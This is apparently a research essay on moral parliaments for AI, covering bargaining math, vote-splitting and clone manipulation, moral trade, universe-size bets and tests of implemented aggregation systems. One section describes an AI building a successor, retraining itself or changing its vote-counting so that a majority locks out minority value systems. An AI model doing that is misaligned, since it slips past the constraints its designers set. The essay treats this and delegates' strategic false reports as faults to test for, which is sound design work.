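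To see what happens above 0.7, let *p* be the first theory's weight, and suppose the agent holds a lottery that picks the first extreme with probability *q* and the compromise otherwise. The Nash product is

$$(0.7+0.3q)^{p}\,\bigl(0.7(1-q)\bigr)^{1-p}$$

Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

$$q=\frac{p-0.7}{0.3}$$

Now suppose the two theories start with equal weight, but the designer lists the first theory several times and counts each entry once.

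| Times the first theory is listed | Its weight | Chance of its extreme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0% |
| 3 | 3/4 | 17% |
| 4 | 4/5 | 33% |
| 10 | 10/11 | 70% |

A second listing does no harm here, but ten listings give a 70% chance of an outcome that is worthless under the other theory. In general, a compromise that both theories score at *c*, with *c* above 0.5, is safe until one theory's weight exceeds *c*. A compromise scored at 0.95 would still be safe with ten listings, while one scored at 0.6 would be at risk with two.

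Maximising expected choiceworthiness has the same threshold if the two theories' scores are on a common scale. But at a weight of 0.71 it is certain to select the extreme outcome, while the Nash formula gives that outcome a probability of about 3%.

When the disagreement point is each theory's worst outcome, the threshold doesn't depend on how bad the extreme is for the other theory. Suppose the first extreme is a catastrophe under the second theory, with a score of −9 instead of 0. The second theory's gain from the compromise is then 9.7 instead of 0.7. This multiplies every lottery's product by the same factor, so ten listings still give a 70% chance of catastrophe. If the disagreement point is instead a status quo that both theories score at 0, the threshold rises to 0.97. The chance of the extreme also can't go above about 7%, because above that, the second theory's expected score would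 fall below the status quo's.

The compromise is less secure under the random dictator point. With credences as exponents, it is safe only for weights between about 0.44 and 0.56, and with equal exponents, between 0.42 and 0.58. The lottery already gives a theory with a weight of 0.6 an expected value of 0.6, so a compromise worth 0.7 adds only 0.1.

A designer could forbid the agent from using lotteries. The compromise would then win at any weight below 1, because each extreme gives one theory no gain and so has a product of zero. However, if the theories disagreed about a yes-or-no question, both answers would have a product of zero and the formula couldn't choose between them.

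### A trade that gives a small view 99%

A view can get most of the universe even if the designer has measured every weight correctly. Suppose a view with 10% of the weight wants as much utilitronium as possible and has linear values. The other 90% belongs to a view that is fully satisfied with 1% of all resources, which it would use for a flourishing human civilisation. Both get nothing without agreement. If the majority gets a share *x* of up to 1%, the Nash product is

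$$(100x)^{0.9}(1-x)^{0.1}$$

This rises all the way to *x* = 0.01. Beyond that, the majority gains nothing and the minority loses, so the minority gets 99%.

If the majority claimed to have linear values, the minority would get only 10%. But the majority would be no better off, since 1% already satisfies it completely. Unlike the party with square-root values, this majority has no reason to hide its diminishing returns, so a strategyproof rule wouldn't make the 99% outcome any less likely.

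Whether this outcome is a failure depends on what the parliament is for. If it should satisfy each value system as far as possible, this is an excellent bargain, because the majority gets 100% of what it wants and the minority gets 99%. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) presents a similar deal as a reason for optimism. People with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into their utopia, total utilitarians take all the other reachable galaxies, and both groups get close to the best future they can imagine. This is a large-scale example of the exchanges described in Ord's *Moral Trade*, after which both sides think the world is a better place.

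However, if the parliament is meant to limit utilitronium to roughly its supporters' share of the seats, it has failed. The earlier estimate that a theory with a tenth of the weight would get about a tenth of the resources assumed that every theory had linear values. When some theories are easily satisfied, they leave most of the universe to the others.

The minority's share also depends on whether the designer has understood the majority. Most people have never had to say what distant galaxies should contain. A survey about homes, health and families might suggest that people need very little, because it didn't ask about anything else.

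### If the majority objects to utilitronium anywhere

A contributor to *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts two views about AI successors. On the "humanity forever" view, a future run by AIs might seem empty even if those AIs reflected carefully on morality and did nothing offensive. On the "worthy successor" view, a great future must be radically different from humanity today. The contributor thinks people who hold these views may be able to trade with each other.

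Trade is easier if the first group considers the other's future worthless rather than bad. A galaxy of utilitronium is then no worse to them than an empty one, so they lose nothing by giving away an empty galaxy. If they find utilitronium horrible, every converted star makes the deal worse for them.

To include this in the example, suppose the majority still scores its own 1% at 1, but would subtract *h* if the whole universe became utilitronium, and proportionally less if only part of it did. If a share *y* is converted, the minority scores *y* and the majority scores 1 − *hy*. With a disagreement point of zero for both, the product is

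$$y^{0.1}(1-hy)^{0.9}$$

This peaks at *y* = 0.1/*h*, unless that exceeds the 99% available. The table compares this with a disagreement point set at each view's worst outcome, which is −*h* for the majority.

| Strength of the objection (*h*) | Utilitronium, from zero | Majority's score | Utilitronium, from worst outcomes | Majority's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 | 99% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.9 | 60% | 0.88 |
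| 1 | 10% | 0.9 | 20% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.9 | 11% | −0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.9 | 10.1% | −9.1 |

As objections strengthen from zero, the amount of utilitronium falls. The majority's score stays at 0.9 in the last four rows, because the minority's weight always lets it impose a loss of 0.1.

With the worst-outcome point, however, the guaranteed minimum that keeps small views from being ignored also keeps utilitronium from falling below 10% of the universe. A majority that intensely hates utilitronium then ends up far worse off than if the agent had left the universe empty.

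Taking these objections into account also gives the majority a reason to exaggerate. If *h* is really 1 and the majority claims it is 10, the minority's share falls from 10% to 1% and the majority's true score rises from 0.9 to 0.99. The designer would have trouble disproving the claim, since nobody has lived with utilitronium.

Letting the majority forbid whatever it dislikes would prevent utilitronium, but it would also threaten other minority projects, such as a galaxy of unfamiliar but happy minds. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that majority rule could ban things that a minority values highly and the majority doesn't especially value. They compare this in a footnote to how most rich countries treat MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which are arguably not very harmful to society and matter a lot to some people.

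A deal is easier to reach when the objection is narrower. Tomasik gives toy examples in which people who mainly want to reduce suffering could gain from trade. They might object to suffering in any galaxy, but a utilitarian could agree to create only minds that never suffer, perhaps while giving up little. No similar change would satisfy someone who objects to utilitronium as such.

### When trade has little to offer

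MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on trade because they don't expect people to agree about what is good. They think only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value, and that most people with power are unlikely to settle on the right one and try to bring it about. They consider it more realistic to hope that a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, aims for the right future and gets most of what it wants by trading with everyone else.

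They see many opportunities for such trade. Some groups might care most about our solar system or planets where humans could live, while others might not mind where their resources are. Groups can also differ in how soon they want things and how willing they are to take risks, for example on a distant galaxy that aliens might already have settled. Superintelligent AIs could make contracts that nobody can break and negotiate on everyone's behalf with little effort.

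The groups could also share resources by creating what the essay calls hybrid goods. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could fill the universe with beings who are both blissful and wise. Suppose each group scores this outcome at 0.8, where 1 is a universe devoted entirely to its own ideal. With equal weights and value linear in resources, splitting the universe equally would give each group only 0.5.

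Such gains are less likely when both views have linear values and very specific ideals. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that similar views can have even less to gain from each other. In their example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree about which deity to worship, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie could probably make a better deal with Claudia than with Bob, because nobody can combine worship of two rival deities. The same may be true of two groups of utilitarians who agree that only pleasure matters but disagree about which experience is most pleasant.

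Easily satisfied views may also become less common. People who get very rich run out of ordinary things to want, so they use further resources on wants that are never satisfied. These wants needn't be moral. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention collecting galaxies, building ever more shrines to oneself and making thousands of blissful copies of oneself. They guess very roughly that altruists will be ten times as common among people with approximately linear preferences as in the whole population. For example, if one person in 100 is an altruist, about one in ten people with approximately linear preferences would be.

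In the 99% example, these proportions would change who benefits from the majority's modest needs. If utilitarians held only 1% of the weight and other linear views held 9%, the utilitarians would get 9.9% of the universe and the others 89.1%. Most of the universe might then go to private collections of galaxies, or to shrines.

The timing of the negotiations also matters, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out. Suppose the majority, with 90% of the weight, scores its first 1% of resources at 1 and all the rest at only 0.1 more. If it bargains before it has anything, the formula still gives the utilitronium view 99%, because more resources would raise the majority's score so little. If it bargains after securing its 1%, the formula counts only further gains, which are linear. The majority gets nine tenths of the remainder, and the utilitronium view gets 9.9% of the universe. A designer could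 therefore change the minority's share tenfold by choosing when the parliament meets, without changing anyone's values or seats.

Another reason to begin early is that nobody yet knows what they would value after long reflection, so people might now accept a fair procedure that they would reject once they knew it would go against them. But if most people are still thinking about their ordinary needs, an early start would favour views on which more resources are always better.

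MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about threats. In a footnote, they suppose that executed threats use up 1% of all resources. If good and bad things count equally, the future loses at most 2 percentage points of its value, one for the missing good and one for the harm. If bad things count 100 times as much, the harm outweighs everything good in the other 99%. Concentrated power is another obstacle, because a small group is less likely to include anyone with the right values.

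Groups must also be able to act together. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* uses a toy example in which people can fund either simulations of themselves or "consensium", a good they all want more of. Each person would rather fund their own simulations and have the others fund consensium. The article therefore warns against dividing the future among millions of independent owners with no way to make anyone contribute. The moral marketplace, where each theory can spend its own resources as it likes, has this problem unless its contracts can bind everyone.

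On balance, these arguments made MacAskill somewhat more hopeful. In his 2022 book, he put the expected value of the future, assuming humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He now puts it at 5% to 10%. He and Moorhouse still don't think a mostly great future is likely.

### A tenth of the universe or a one-in-ten chance of all of it

The Nash formula scores splitting a charitable budget the same as staking all of it on a weighted draw, and this matters much more for an AI. If all values are linear, giving utilitronium 10% of the universe is as good as a draw with a 10% chance of utilitronium everywhere, because both give the utilitronium view an expected score of 0.1 and the other view 0.9.

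The formula is equivalent to maximising

$$\sum_i p_i\log\bigl(\mathbb{E}[u_i]-d_i\bigr)$$

where $\mathbb{E}[u_i]$ is theory $i$'s score averaged over chance events. The logarithm penalises outcomes that leave one theory expecting very little. But it comes after the averaging, so it doesn't penalise the risk that a theory will actually get nothing.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the difference with two acts and two equally likely states of the world. The first act gives one theory 2 and the other 1, and the state determines which theory gets 2. The second act gives 2 to the same theory in both states and 1 to the other. With equal credences and fallbacks of zero, the Nash products are 1.5 and about 1.41, so the first act wins, although one theory still gets twice as much as the other in either state.

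They think this kind of caution is dubious at best, because people who want to split a donation usually don't want to toss a coin instead. In the 2019 forum thread *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, richard_ngo asks why we shouldn't instead dismiss that intuition as misguided. People often split donations among charities even when they have no moral doubts and one charity would do the most good.

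That is a fair reply for small donations. It is less convincing when the stake is everything that will ever exist. But a delegate with linear values can't object to the gamble, because by definition it values a 90% chance of the universe as much as 90% of the universe. If the people it represents would be horrified by the gamble, their values aren't linear and the delegate has misrepresented them.

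Small practical details could decide between the split and the draw. If keeping the two parts of a divided universe apart used up 1% of all resources, the split's scores would fall to 0.099 and 0.891, and the agent would hold the draw. If the majority had slightly diminishing returns, the split could be better. With square-root values, for instance, the majority would score 90% of the universe at 0.95 and a 90% chance of everything at 0.9.

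In a footnote, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a defence of randomising. If many donors each hold a 90–10 draw, their combined donations will almost certainly split close to 90–10. They reply that this uses a rule for moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem among donors. The defence fails for a single AI deciding about the whole universe, because there are no other draws to average out the result.

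A designer could require the agent to divide resources whenever the formula ranks a division and a lottery equally. If division is slightly wasteful, the designer would have to accept some waste or give every delegate slightly diminishing returns to rule out the lottery. Either choice would make a utilitarian delegate worse off by its own standards, though probably not by much.

### Deals about the size of the universe

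Delegates can also gamble on facts that nobody knows yet. In *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* (2014), Wei Dai describes a deal between Tom, a total utilitarian who cares about the far future almost as much as about today, and Eve, an egoist who doesn't. They think there is a 50% chance that the universe can support only about 10¹²⁰ computations. Otherwise, it can support at least 3^^^3, a number far too large to write out in digits.

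Tom and Eve both gain from a deal in which he gives her everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe turns out to be small, and she gives him $100,000 if it is large. Tom would accept terms that look bad for him because a large universe could contain so much more happiness that he wants any extra resources he can get there.

Dai realised that delegates in a moral parliament would make similar deals, trading votes in one possible universe for votes in another. When he wrote, physicists' best guess was that our universe is the small kind. If his parliament had met while the question was still open, the delegates who care about filling the universe with happy lives would have traded away their votes in a small universe, the case that seems to have come true. Delegates who care little about the far future would now effectively run his parliament.

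The deal can produce extreme outcomes in both directions. Suppose the two sides have equal weight, and without a deal each would get half the resources of whichever universe exists. The utilitarians care almost only about the large universe, while the others care about their share equally in both. Under the Nash formula, the utilitarians get 75% of the large universe and none of the small one. Before anyone knows which universe exists, both sides prefer this to having no deal. The utilitarians get three quarters of nearly everything they care about instead of half, and the others' average share rises from 50% to 62.5%. But if the universe turns out to be small, the utilitarians have no influence, even though they make up half the parliament.

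One commenter thought a parliament should hand over resources only through deals that depend on what people discover later. The reply was that Eve's delegates want Tom's delegates to have less power in any case, while Tom's are willing to give up power in a short future to get more in an open-ended one. Both sides would therefore still support a deal that takes power from Tom's delegates if the universe is small.

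Dai said the puzzle had made him more sceptical of the parliament, but he thought it also affected other approaches to moral uncertainty. Without trades between theories, the agent may choose an option that is no better under any theory than some alternative, but allowing trades may lead to deals like Tom and Eve's.

Another commenter raised a broader problem about how far ahead the parliament should decide. A parliament that decides only the next action misses deals between present and future choices that would be better by every theory's standards, but one that settles everything in advance needs some way to respond when the agent learns more about ethics and changes its credences. The commenter leaned toward settling everything in advance, with a plan for every way the credences might change, but admitted that this would be messy.

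Other replies focused on whether the deal could bind anyone. One commenter pointed out that people may be psychologically unable to keep such a bargain, since years of self-sacrifice can make them less productive. The commenter also thought no hypothetical deal was needed to explain why people should do more for the long term in a large universe, since their efforts would be more valuable there.

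These replies may be enough for a human who never held a parliament, since no delegate signed a contract. But an AI that ran one from the start could make real contracts and keep them. Besides the size of the reachable universe, delegates might bet on whether aliens have settled distant galaxies or whether digital minds can be conscious.

A designer could hold delegates only to contracts they would have made with today's evidence. If everyone now knows that the universe is small, the delegates would have had no reason to bet on its size, so the deal lapses and each side keeps half. But delegates who knew this rule would expect their bets to lapse whenever the evidence arrived, so they would lose the gains that made both sides want the deal.

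In the 2019 thread, Dai called the puzzle a central open problem for the parliament and noted that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's paper didn't seem to address it. One commenter suggested giving all delegates the same discount rate, or seating four delegates, one for each combination of altruism or egoism with a high or low rate, but suspected that similar problems could arise without discounting. Tom and Eve could still bet if they had the same discount rate, as long as Tom cared about the number of happy lives and Eve only about her own.

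In the follow-up *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai acknowledges that a total utilitarian may reject the argument. He suggests that they could then look for things to care about that might matter far more than using all of our universe's resources.

### Successors that leave some delegates out

In Dai's puzzle, the delegates who lose their influence have agreed to the deal, but a majority could also remove a minority without its consent. One participant in the *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* reports a problem from two Boston workshops in the MIRIx series, which was linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. An AI that combines several value systems by something like voting may consider building a more powerful successor that represents only some of them. The value systems represented in the successor will support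 the plan, and the others will oppose it.

The workshop participants called this the problem of ensemble stability and couldn't solve it. They wanted either a voting system that would never approve such a successor or a special rule for building successors. Every voting system they tried failed. A special rule needs a definition of "successor" without loopholes, which is hard to write because an AI could achieve the same result by retraining itself, giving a smaller system control of its factories, or changing how it counts votes.

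Suppose three value systems hold 35, 35 and 30 seats, all have linear values, and each would get resources in proportion to its seats if the parliament stayed as it is. The first two could build a successor that serves only them, and equally. Their shares would each rise from 35% to 50%, while the third's would fall from 30% to nothing.

Newberry and Ord's pretended lottery gives some protection. If the first two vote for their successor, they expect it to win with a 70% chance. The third can respond by voting for a successor that serves only itself, which would have a 30% chance. Each of the first two then expects 70% of a half, or 35%, the same as before. They gain nothing by excluding the third, and if they had diminishing returns they would prefer not to. Without diminishing returns, they would be indifferent, and if they went ahead, the agent would count 70 votes to 30 and build their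 successor.

Another participant compared such a successor to an irreversible majority bloc. Before knowing which proposals would come up or in what order, each delegate would have a reason to agree not to vote for exclusion, if all of them expected a lottery. But the participant suspected that some would refuse to sign the agreement if they expected a chance to lock their opponents out first.

Under plain majority rule, potential coalition partners might have good reason to distrust one another. Suppose the seats are divided 40, 35 and 25. If the two largest value systems exclude the third and keep their seats, the largest has 40 of the remaining 75, a majority, and can then build another successor that serves only itself. The smaller partner in any pair would be excluded next, so a value system that looks one step ahead should refuse that role.

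That protection disappears if the partners can guarantee each other's shares. The unbreakable contracts that MacAskill and Moorhouse hope will make moral trade possible could also hold together a coalition that excludes others. The first successor could be an AI that cannot change the division between the two partners.

The Nash formula rejects such a successor as long as the excluded value system still counts in the product, because that system would gain nothing and the product would be zero. But this works only if the AI applies the formula to every decision that could change which value systems are represented. If it decided when to retrain itself by majority vote, the majority could use that vote to remove the minority from the formula.

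## What implementations have shown and how to test a design

Several research groups have written software that combines value systems, and others have studied the same problem in formal models. Both use small decisions, such as which burning room a robot should enter, but some of the faults that theory predicts already appear in these simple cases.

### Agents on a trolley track

In 2017, Kyle Bogosian discussed moral uncertainty in AI but presented no algorithms or experiments. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents to act on two moral theories at once. The agents move around a small grid and face versions of the trolley problem. Under utilitarianism, everyone who comes to harm counts, while under deontology only harm that the agent causes counts. The designer sets the credence in each theory and can change it without retraining the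 agent.

Ecoffet and Lehman compared two voting rules. In the first, Nash voting (which is distinct from the Nash bargaining solution), each theory has a learning program with a budget of votes, which it can spend for or against any action. The agent weights the votes by its credence in each theory and takes the action with the highest total. Each program learns to vote in whatever way best serves its theory, so it can vote tactically.

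In a single trolley problem, both programs spent their whole budgets on their preferred action, so the theory with more credence prevailed however many people were on the track. Ecoffet and Lehman then gave the agent two trolley problems in a row, without revealing in advance how many people the second would involve. This time the programs saved votes when the first problem had low stakes, so the number of people affected the outcome. As with Jenny's two choices, the result depended on how many decisions were on the agenda.

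In another version, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, let it hit a larger group, or compromise by redirecting it toward two people. Deontology counts redirecting as bad and pushing as much worse. Nash voting almost never redirected the trolley. It sometimes did so after the programs had trained against opponents with unpredictable theories, so the predictability of opponents was part of the problem. Nash voting was also hard to train to a stable result.

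The second rule, variance voting, takes away the delegates' freedom to vote tactically. The agent reads each theory's scores directly and picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(a)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $C_i$ is the credence in theory $i$, $Q_i(a)$ is the theory's score for the action, and $\mu_i$ is its average score for the available actions. The variance of the theory's scores between actions, averaged over the situations the agent meets, is $\sigma_i^2$, and dividing by $\sigma_i$ gives every theory's scores the same spread. With this rule, the agent chose the compromise when the credences were fairly close, and its choices varied with the number of people at risk.

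Variance voting showed a weakness when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button that neither theory recommends pressing. Doomsday scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, so the button widens the spread of the utilitarian scores more, and dividing by that spread shrinks the utilitarian preference between the other two options. In many cases the agent stopped diverting the trolley and did nothing, while Nash voting was unaffected. If there are five people on the track and we equalise the variance over this one decision, diverting the trolley requires more than 50% credence in utilitarianism without the button and more than 89% with it.

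### Later rules and tools

Equalising the variance is one way to stop a theory from winning just because its numbers are large. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) looks for rules that do this without rescaling. It presents a formal model, using the example of the firefighting robot that Szabo and Modgil later placed in a blockaded hospital. In this version, the robot has time for only one room. One person has collapsed in the right-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are trapped behind the left-hand door.

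| | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 99% | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology | 1% | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Weighted average | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

The credences reflect how many of the robot's stakeholders support each theory. If the robot maximises expected choiceworthiness, it goes right, because a theory with 1% of the credence outweighs one with 99%. Szabo and colleagues prove that under this rule, theories with an arbitrarily small combined credence can determine the whole ranking of options. The same is true if the robot picks the option whose worst score is least bad.

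Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives, a trimmed average and a weighted median, and both send the robot left. The trimmed average ignores the theories with the highest and lowest scores for each option, up to a fixed share of the credence at each end. Trimming 10% at each end stops theories with up to 10% of the credence from dominating, but does not stop theories with more. In this example, the robot would go left if deontology had 10% of the credence but right if it had 11%. The median never lets a minority dominate, but it lets a theory with more than half the credence decide everything, whatever is at stake for the others. Szabo and colleagues therefore lean toward moderate trimming.

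In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) applied expected choiceworthiness to language models. They trained three copies of a text model on examples labelled "utilitarianism", "deontology" and "virtue", and gave them equal weight on the basis of the PhilPapers Survey. They report that the combined judgements correlate to some extent with commonsense morality and can be at least as appropriate as those of existing methods. For part of the evaluation, three doctoral students in philosophy judged 40 sampled statements.

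It's doubtful that the three models represented their theories. The crowdworkers who produced the utilitarian examples rated only the wellbeing of the person in each sentence, although a utilitarian would count everyone affected. The virtue model picked the character trait that best fitted an action and scored the action by how positive the word for that trait sounds. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that the data don't follow the theories exactly, and used the data because no other dataset was based on ethical theories. With delegates like these, utilitarianism could go unrepresented even if the parliament's voting rule passed every test.

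In 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities released the Moral Parliament Tool, a public website that divides a charitable budget. Users enter their credences in various worldviews, which get delegates in proportion, and then choose among several voting and bargaining rules. The organisation's *Metanormative Methods* explains the choices behind the tool. It gives no results from runs of the tool, but it is precise enough to calculate what some of the default settings imply.

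By default, a worldview's satisfaction rises with the square root of the money its projects get, and under approval voting its delegates approve any budget that gives them at least 80% of their maximum satisfaction. Suppose there are two worldviews and each cares only about a different project. Each approves only budgets that give its own project at least 64% of the money (0.8 squared), so no budget is approved by both. An equal split gives each 71% of its maximum satisfaction, so both would approve it if the threshold were 70%. Whether these two worldviews can compromise therefore depends on an adjustable setting, though worldviews that share some projects would find agreement easier.

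The square root also makes compromise look easier than it may be for an AI. It gives money diminishing returns, so even a single worldview favors spreading money over several projects. Users can switch off diminishing returns, and would need to do so to represent a utilitarian who values the millionth galaxy as much as the first.

Szabo and Modgil give a numerical example of their proposal to lower utilitarianism's weight in the blockaded hospital. Utilitarianism starts with a credence of 60% and deontology with 40%. For the left room, which holds the insulin, utilitarianism gets a reliability score of 0.1 and deontology gets 1. One method multiplies each credence by its reliability score and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which leaves utilitarianism with 13% for that room. The other takes the smaller of the credence and the reliability score before rescaling, which leaves it with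 20%. With the second method, the left room scores 0.2 and the right room 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. It would have done so without the adjustment, since the left room scores only 0.6 with the original credences. The example shows how the adjustment works but gives no evidence that it improves decisions.

Some designs don't use weights. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), stakeholders rank the theories, and a lower-ranked theory affects the choice only between options that every higher-ranked theory rates equally. This rules out the bargains a parliament is meant to produce, because nothing that matters to the top theory can be traded for gains to the others.

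### Language models as delegates

Language models can take part in a debate without anyone first turning a theory into numbers. The Uehiro Oxford Institute describes panels of AI personas that debate medical dilemmas, with each persona representing an ethical theory or a group of stakeholders. The personas sometimes cited studies that don't exist. The institute also warns that the choice of personas "drives everything", because certain injustices might never be noticed if the panel lacks, for example, an Indigenous health advocate. Whoever picks the panel therefore has much the same power as whoever writes the list of value systems. The institute suggests peer review to check that the personas represent their views properly.

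Copies of one model can skew a parliament's judgments even without a vote. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), groups of identical agents discussed moral dilemmas for six rounds. For all six language models tested, the groups were more willing to break a moral norm for the greater good than the same model was on its own. Human groups show a similar shift, but the factors that predict it in people mostly didn't explain it in the models.

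These agents were not delegates with assigned theories, so the result doesn't directly measure how a parliament would behave. But it should still worry a designer who plans to give a theory ten votes by seating ten copies of a model. Even a clone-independent formula gives no protection if discussion changes the preferences the copies report.

Another approach tries to reduce disagreement between models. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) combines the judgements of several models and then adjusts the models that stray from the collective opinion. When it adjusted Llama2-7B's representation of deontology and utilitarianism, the model's agreement with the others fell, which the paper attributes to weak initial consensus among the models. Even if such adjustments worked, they would suit a search for one answer better than a parliament,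 where each delegate should keep representing its own value system when the majority disagrees.

### Cases that these systems leave out

None of these systems has to learn values from someone who would gain by lying. Nash voting comes closest, since its delegates vote tactically, but Ecoffet and Lehman wrote down both theories' true scores themselves. They point out that reading a theory's preferences in software is easier than getting honest preferences from people. Rethink Priorities sets strategic voting aside. Kira can do the same when choosing dinner, but a parliament of rival groups can't. The document leaves open whether bargaining worldviews should be allowed to extort one another.

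The systems also don't make choices about anything as large as the long-run future. The doomsday button harms the equivalent of 300 people, and the Moral Parliament Tool divides a charity budget. Lehman and Ecoffet's slides about their agents list larger-scale tests as future work.

Variance voting shows why good behaviour on small problems may not carry over to larger ones. Because it averages the variance over all the situations an agent meets, rare decisions with enormous stakes affect everyday ones. For example, suppose an agent can divert a trolley toward one person to save either 2 or 10 people, and the two cases are equally frequent. If each episode has only that decision, the agent diverts the trolley to save 10 people whenever utilitarianism has at least 42% of the credence. If emergencies with 100 people on the track are added and occur as often as each of the other cases, the same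 decision to save 10 requires 86%.

If one of the decisions affected 10²⁰ future beings, utilitarianism would have almost no influence on the smaller ones. This might be fair if utilitarians got more influence over the largest decision in return, but they might not get it if the stakes were also very high under the other theories. An experiment with only ordinary trolley problems wouldn't reveal these effects.

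### Six tests for a proposed parliament

A designer can look for such faults before giving a parliament any power. In each test below, the designer changes one feature, keeps everything else fixed and compares the results. It's best to run every test twice, once on everyday decisions and once with extreme endpoints among the options.

| Change to the design | What to measure | What signals a fault |
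|---|---|---|
| Split one value system into exact copies that share its weight, then into near-copies | Each system's share of resources or chance of winning | Any change with exact copies; with near-copies, a rival that gains much more than it would if they bargained as one party |
| Merge two similar systems and add up their weights | The outcome, and how good it is for each of the two by its own standards | A different winner, or one of the two losing heavily |
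| Allocate seats by credence, then by population, then by extrapolated views | The outcome under each basis, and after moving a few seats within each | A few seats turning a compromise into an extreme |
| Let one delegate search for its best false report | The liar's true gain and everyone else's loss | A large gain, or a compromise that disappears |
| Move the disagreement point | Each system's share from the lottery, the worst outcomes and a status quo | A small system getting nearly everything, or an option that nobody wants changing the result |
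| Decide several questions separately, then together | Each system's total score over all the questions | Separate decisions that every system considers worse |

One of Szabo and Modgil's two methods fails the first test. Suppose the designer divides utilitarianism's 60% equally among six identical copies, giving each 10%. Under the method that takes the smaller of credence and reliability, every copy keeps its 10% in the left room, because the reliability score there is also 0.1. Together the copies have 60% in that room instead of 20%, so the split cancels the whole adjustment. The robot still goes right, by 1.2 to 0.6, but it would now go left if the left room's utilitarian score were above 2, rather than above 6 as before the split. Under the method that multiplies credence by reliability, the copies still total 13%.

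Testing near-copies takes more judgement, because real disagreements between them should have some effect. The designer can start with exact copies and gradually lower how much each values the others' favourites. The rival's share can then be compared with what it would get if the near-copies had first agreed on a joint position, as in the example with ten utilitarian variants.

Comparing results across seat bases also takes judgement. The bases measure different things, so different outcomes aren't a fault in themselves. But if moving two seats turns a shared universe into one full of utilitronium, no survey or forecast is likely to be accurate enough to set the allocation.

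Under the assumptions of the Moral Parliament Tool, the budget split depends heavily on the disagreement point, which is what would happen if the worldviews made no deal. Suppose one worldview has 70% of the credence and another has 30%, each values only its own project, and satisfaction follows the tool's square-root rule. By default, each worldview spends its own share if there is no deal. Neither can gain from bargaining, so the budget divides 70 to 30. Rethink Priorities mentions two alternatives. In the first, disagreement paralyses the decision-maker and nobody gets anything, which leads to a 50–50 split if the Nash product has one factor per worldview. In the second, the more likely worldview takes over, so it has nothing to gain by bargaining and keeps 100%.

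To test for false reports, the designer can have a program try many possible reports and rate each result by the delegate's true preferences. The search should also cover false names, exaggerated fallbacks and threats if the rules make them possible. A lie that works against almost any opponent is more dangerous than one that requires the delegate to know exactly how opponents will vote.

Parliaments of language models need more test runs, because the same delegates can reach different decisions from one run to the next. If a compromise wins 45% of the time with one version and 55% with another, a designer needs almost 400 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Rewording the delegates' instructions without changing their meaning would also help. If that changes the outcome as much as taking away a tenth of a value system's seats does, the designer can't claim that the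 seats control the result.

### Two tests on the trolley agents

Ecoffet and Lehman publish enough numbers to run two of these tests on variance voting. The table gives their scores for the version with a compromise, when five people are on the main track. They invented altered deontology as a training opponent and don't regard it as a real ethical theory.

| | Push the man | Redirect toward two people | Do nothing |
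|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Altered deontology | −1 | −4 | 0 |

As with the doomsday button, it's simplest to equalise the variance over this one decision. The three rows already have the same variance, so we can weight the scores by credence and add them up.

The first test is a false report, with utilitarianism against ordinary deontology. If both delegates are honest, the agent redirects the trolley whenever utilitarianism has between 25% and 75% of the credence. At 60%, for example, redirecting scores −1.6, pushing −2.2 and doing nothing −3. If the utilitarian delegate instead claims that redirecting is as bad as doing nothing, it reports −1 for pushing and −5 for each of the other two options. Pushing then wins after the agent equalises the variance. The utilitarian's true score rises from −2 to −1, and deontology's falls from −1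 to −4.

That simple lie works when the liar has at least 53% of the credence. The best lie is to report the reverse of deontology's preferences, for example 0 for pushing, −3 for redirecting and −4 for doing nothing. This works with any credence above half, and no report works with less. When deontology has the majority, it can get the agent to do nothing in the same way. The compromise is therefore safe only while the larger delegate is honest, and if both use their best lies, the larger one wins. Nash voting gave the same result when its delegates could vote as they liked, so variance voting produces compromises here because it uses the theories' true scores.

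The second test is to merge theories. Ecoffet and Lehman recommend that an agent first average any theories that share a scale and then treat them as one. Suppose utilitarianism has 45% of the credence, each of the two deontologies has 27.5%, and the designer thinks the deontologies share a scale. If the deontologies stay separate, pushing scores about −1.8 and doing nothing −2.25, so the agent pushes the man.

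If the designer merges the two theories, their average scores are −2.5, −2.5 and 0. Because the theories disagree about pushing and redirecting, averaging partly cancels out their preferences and reduces the variance. Equalising the variance then scales the merged scores up by 44%. The score for pushing drops to about −2.4, and the agent does nothing.

The second result is defensible, since theories with 55% of the credence rank doing nothing first. Merging exact copies doesn't cause this problem, because averaging them leaves the variance unchanged. The more two merged theories disagree, the more the rule amplifies what they have in common. A designer who wanted to protect the large man could therefore argue that the two deontologies belong on the same scale.
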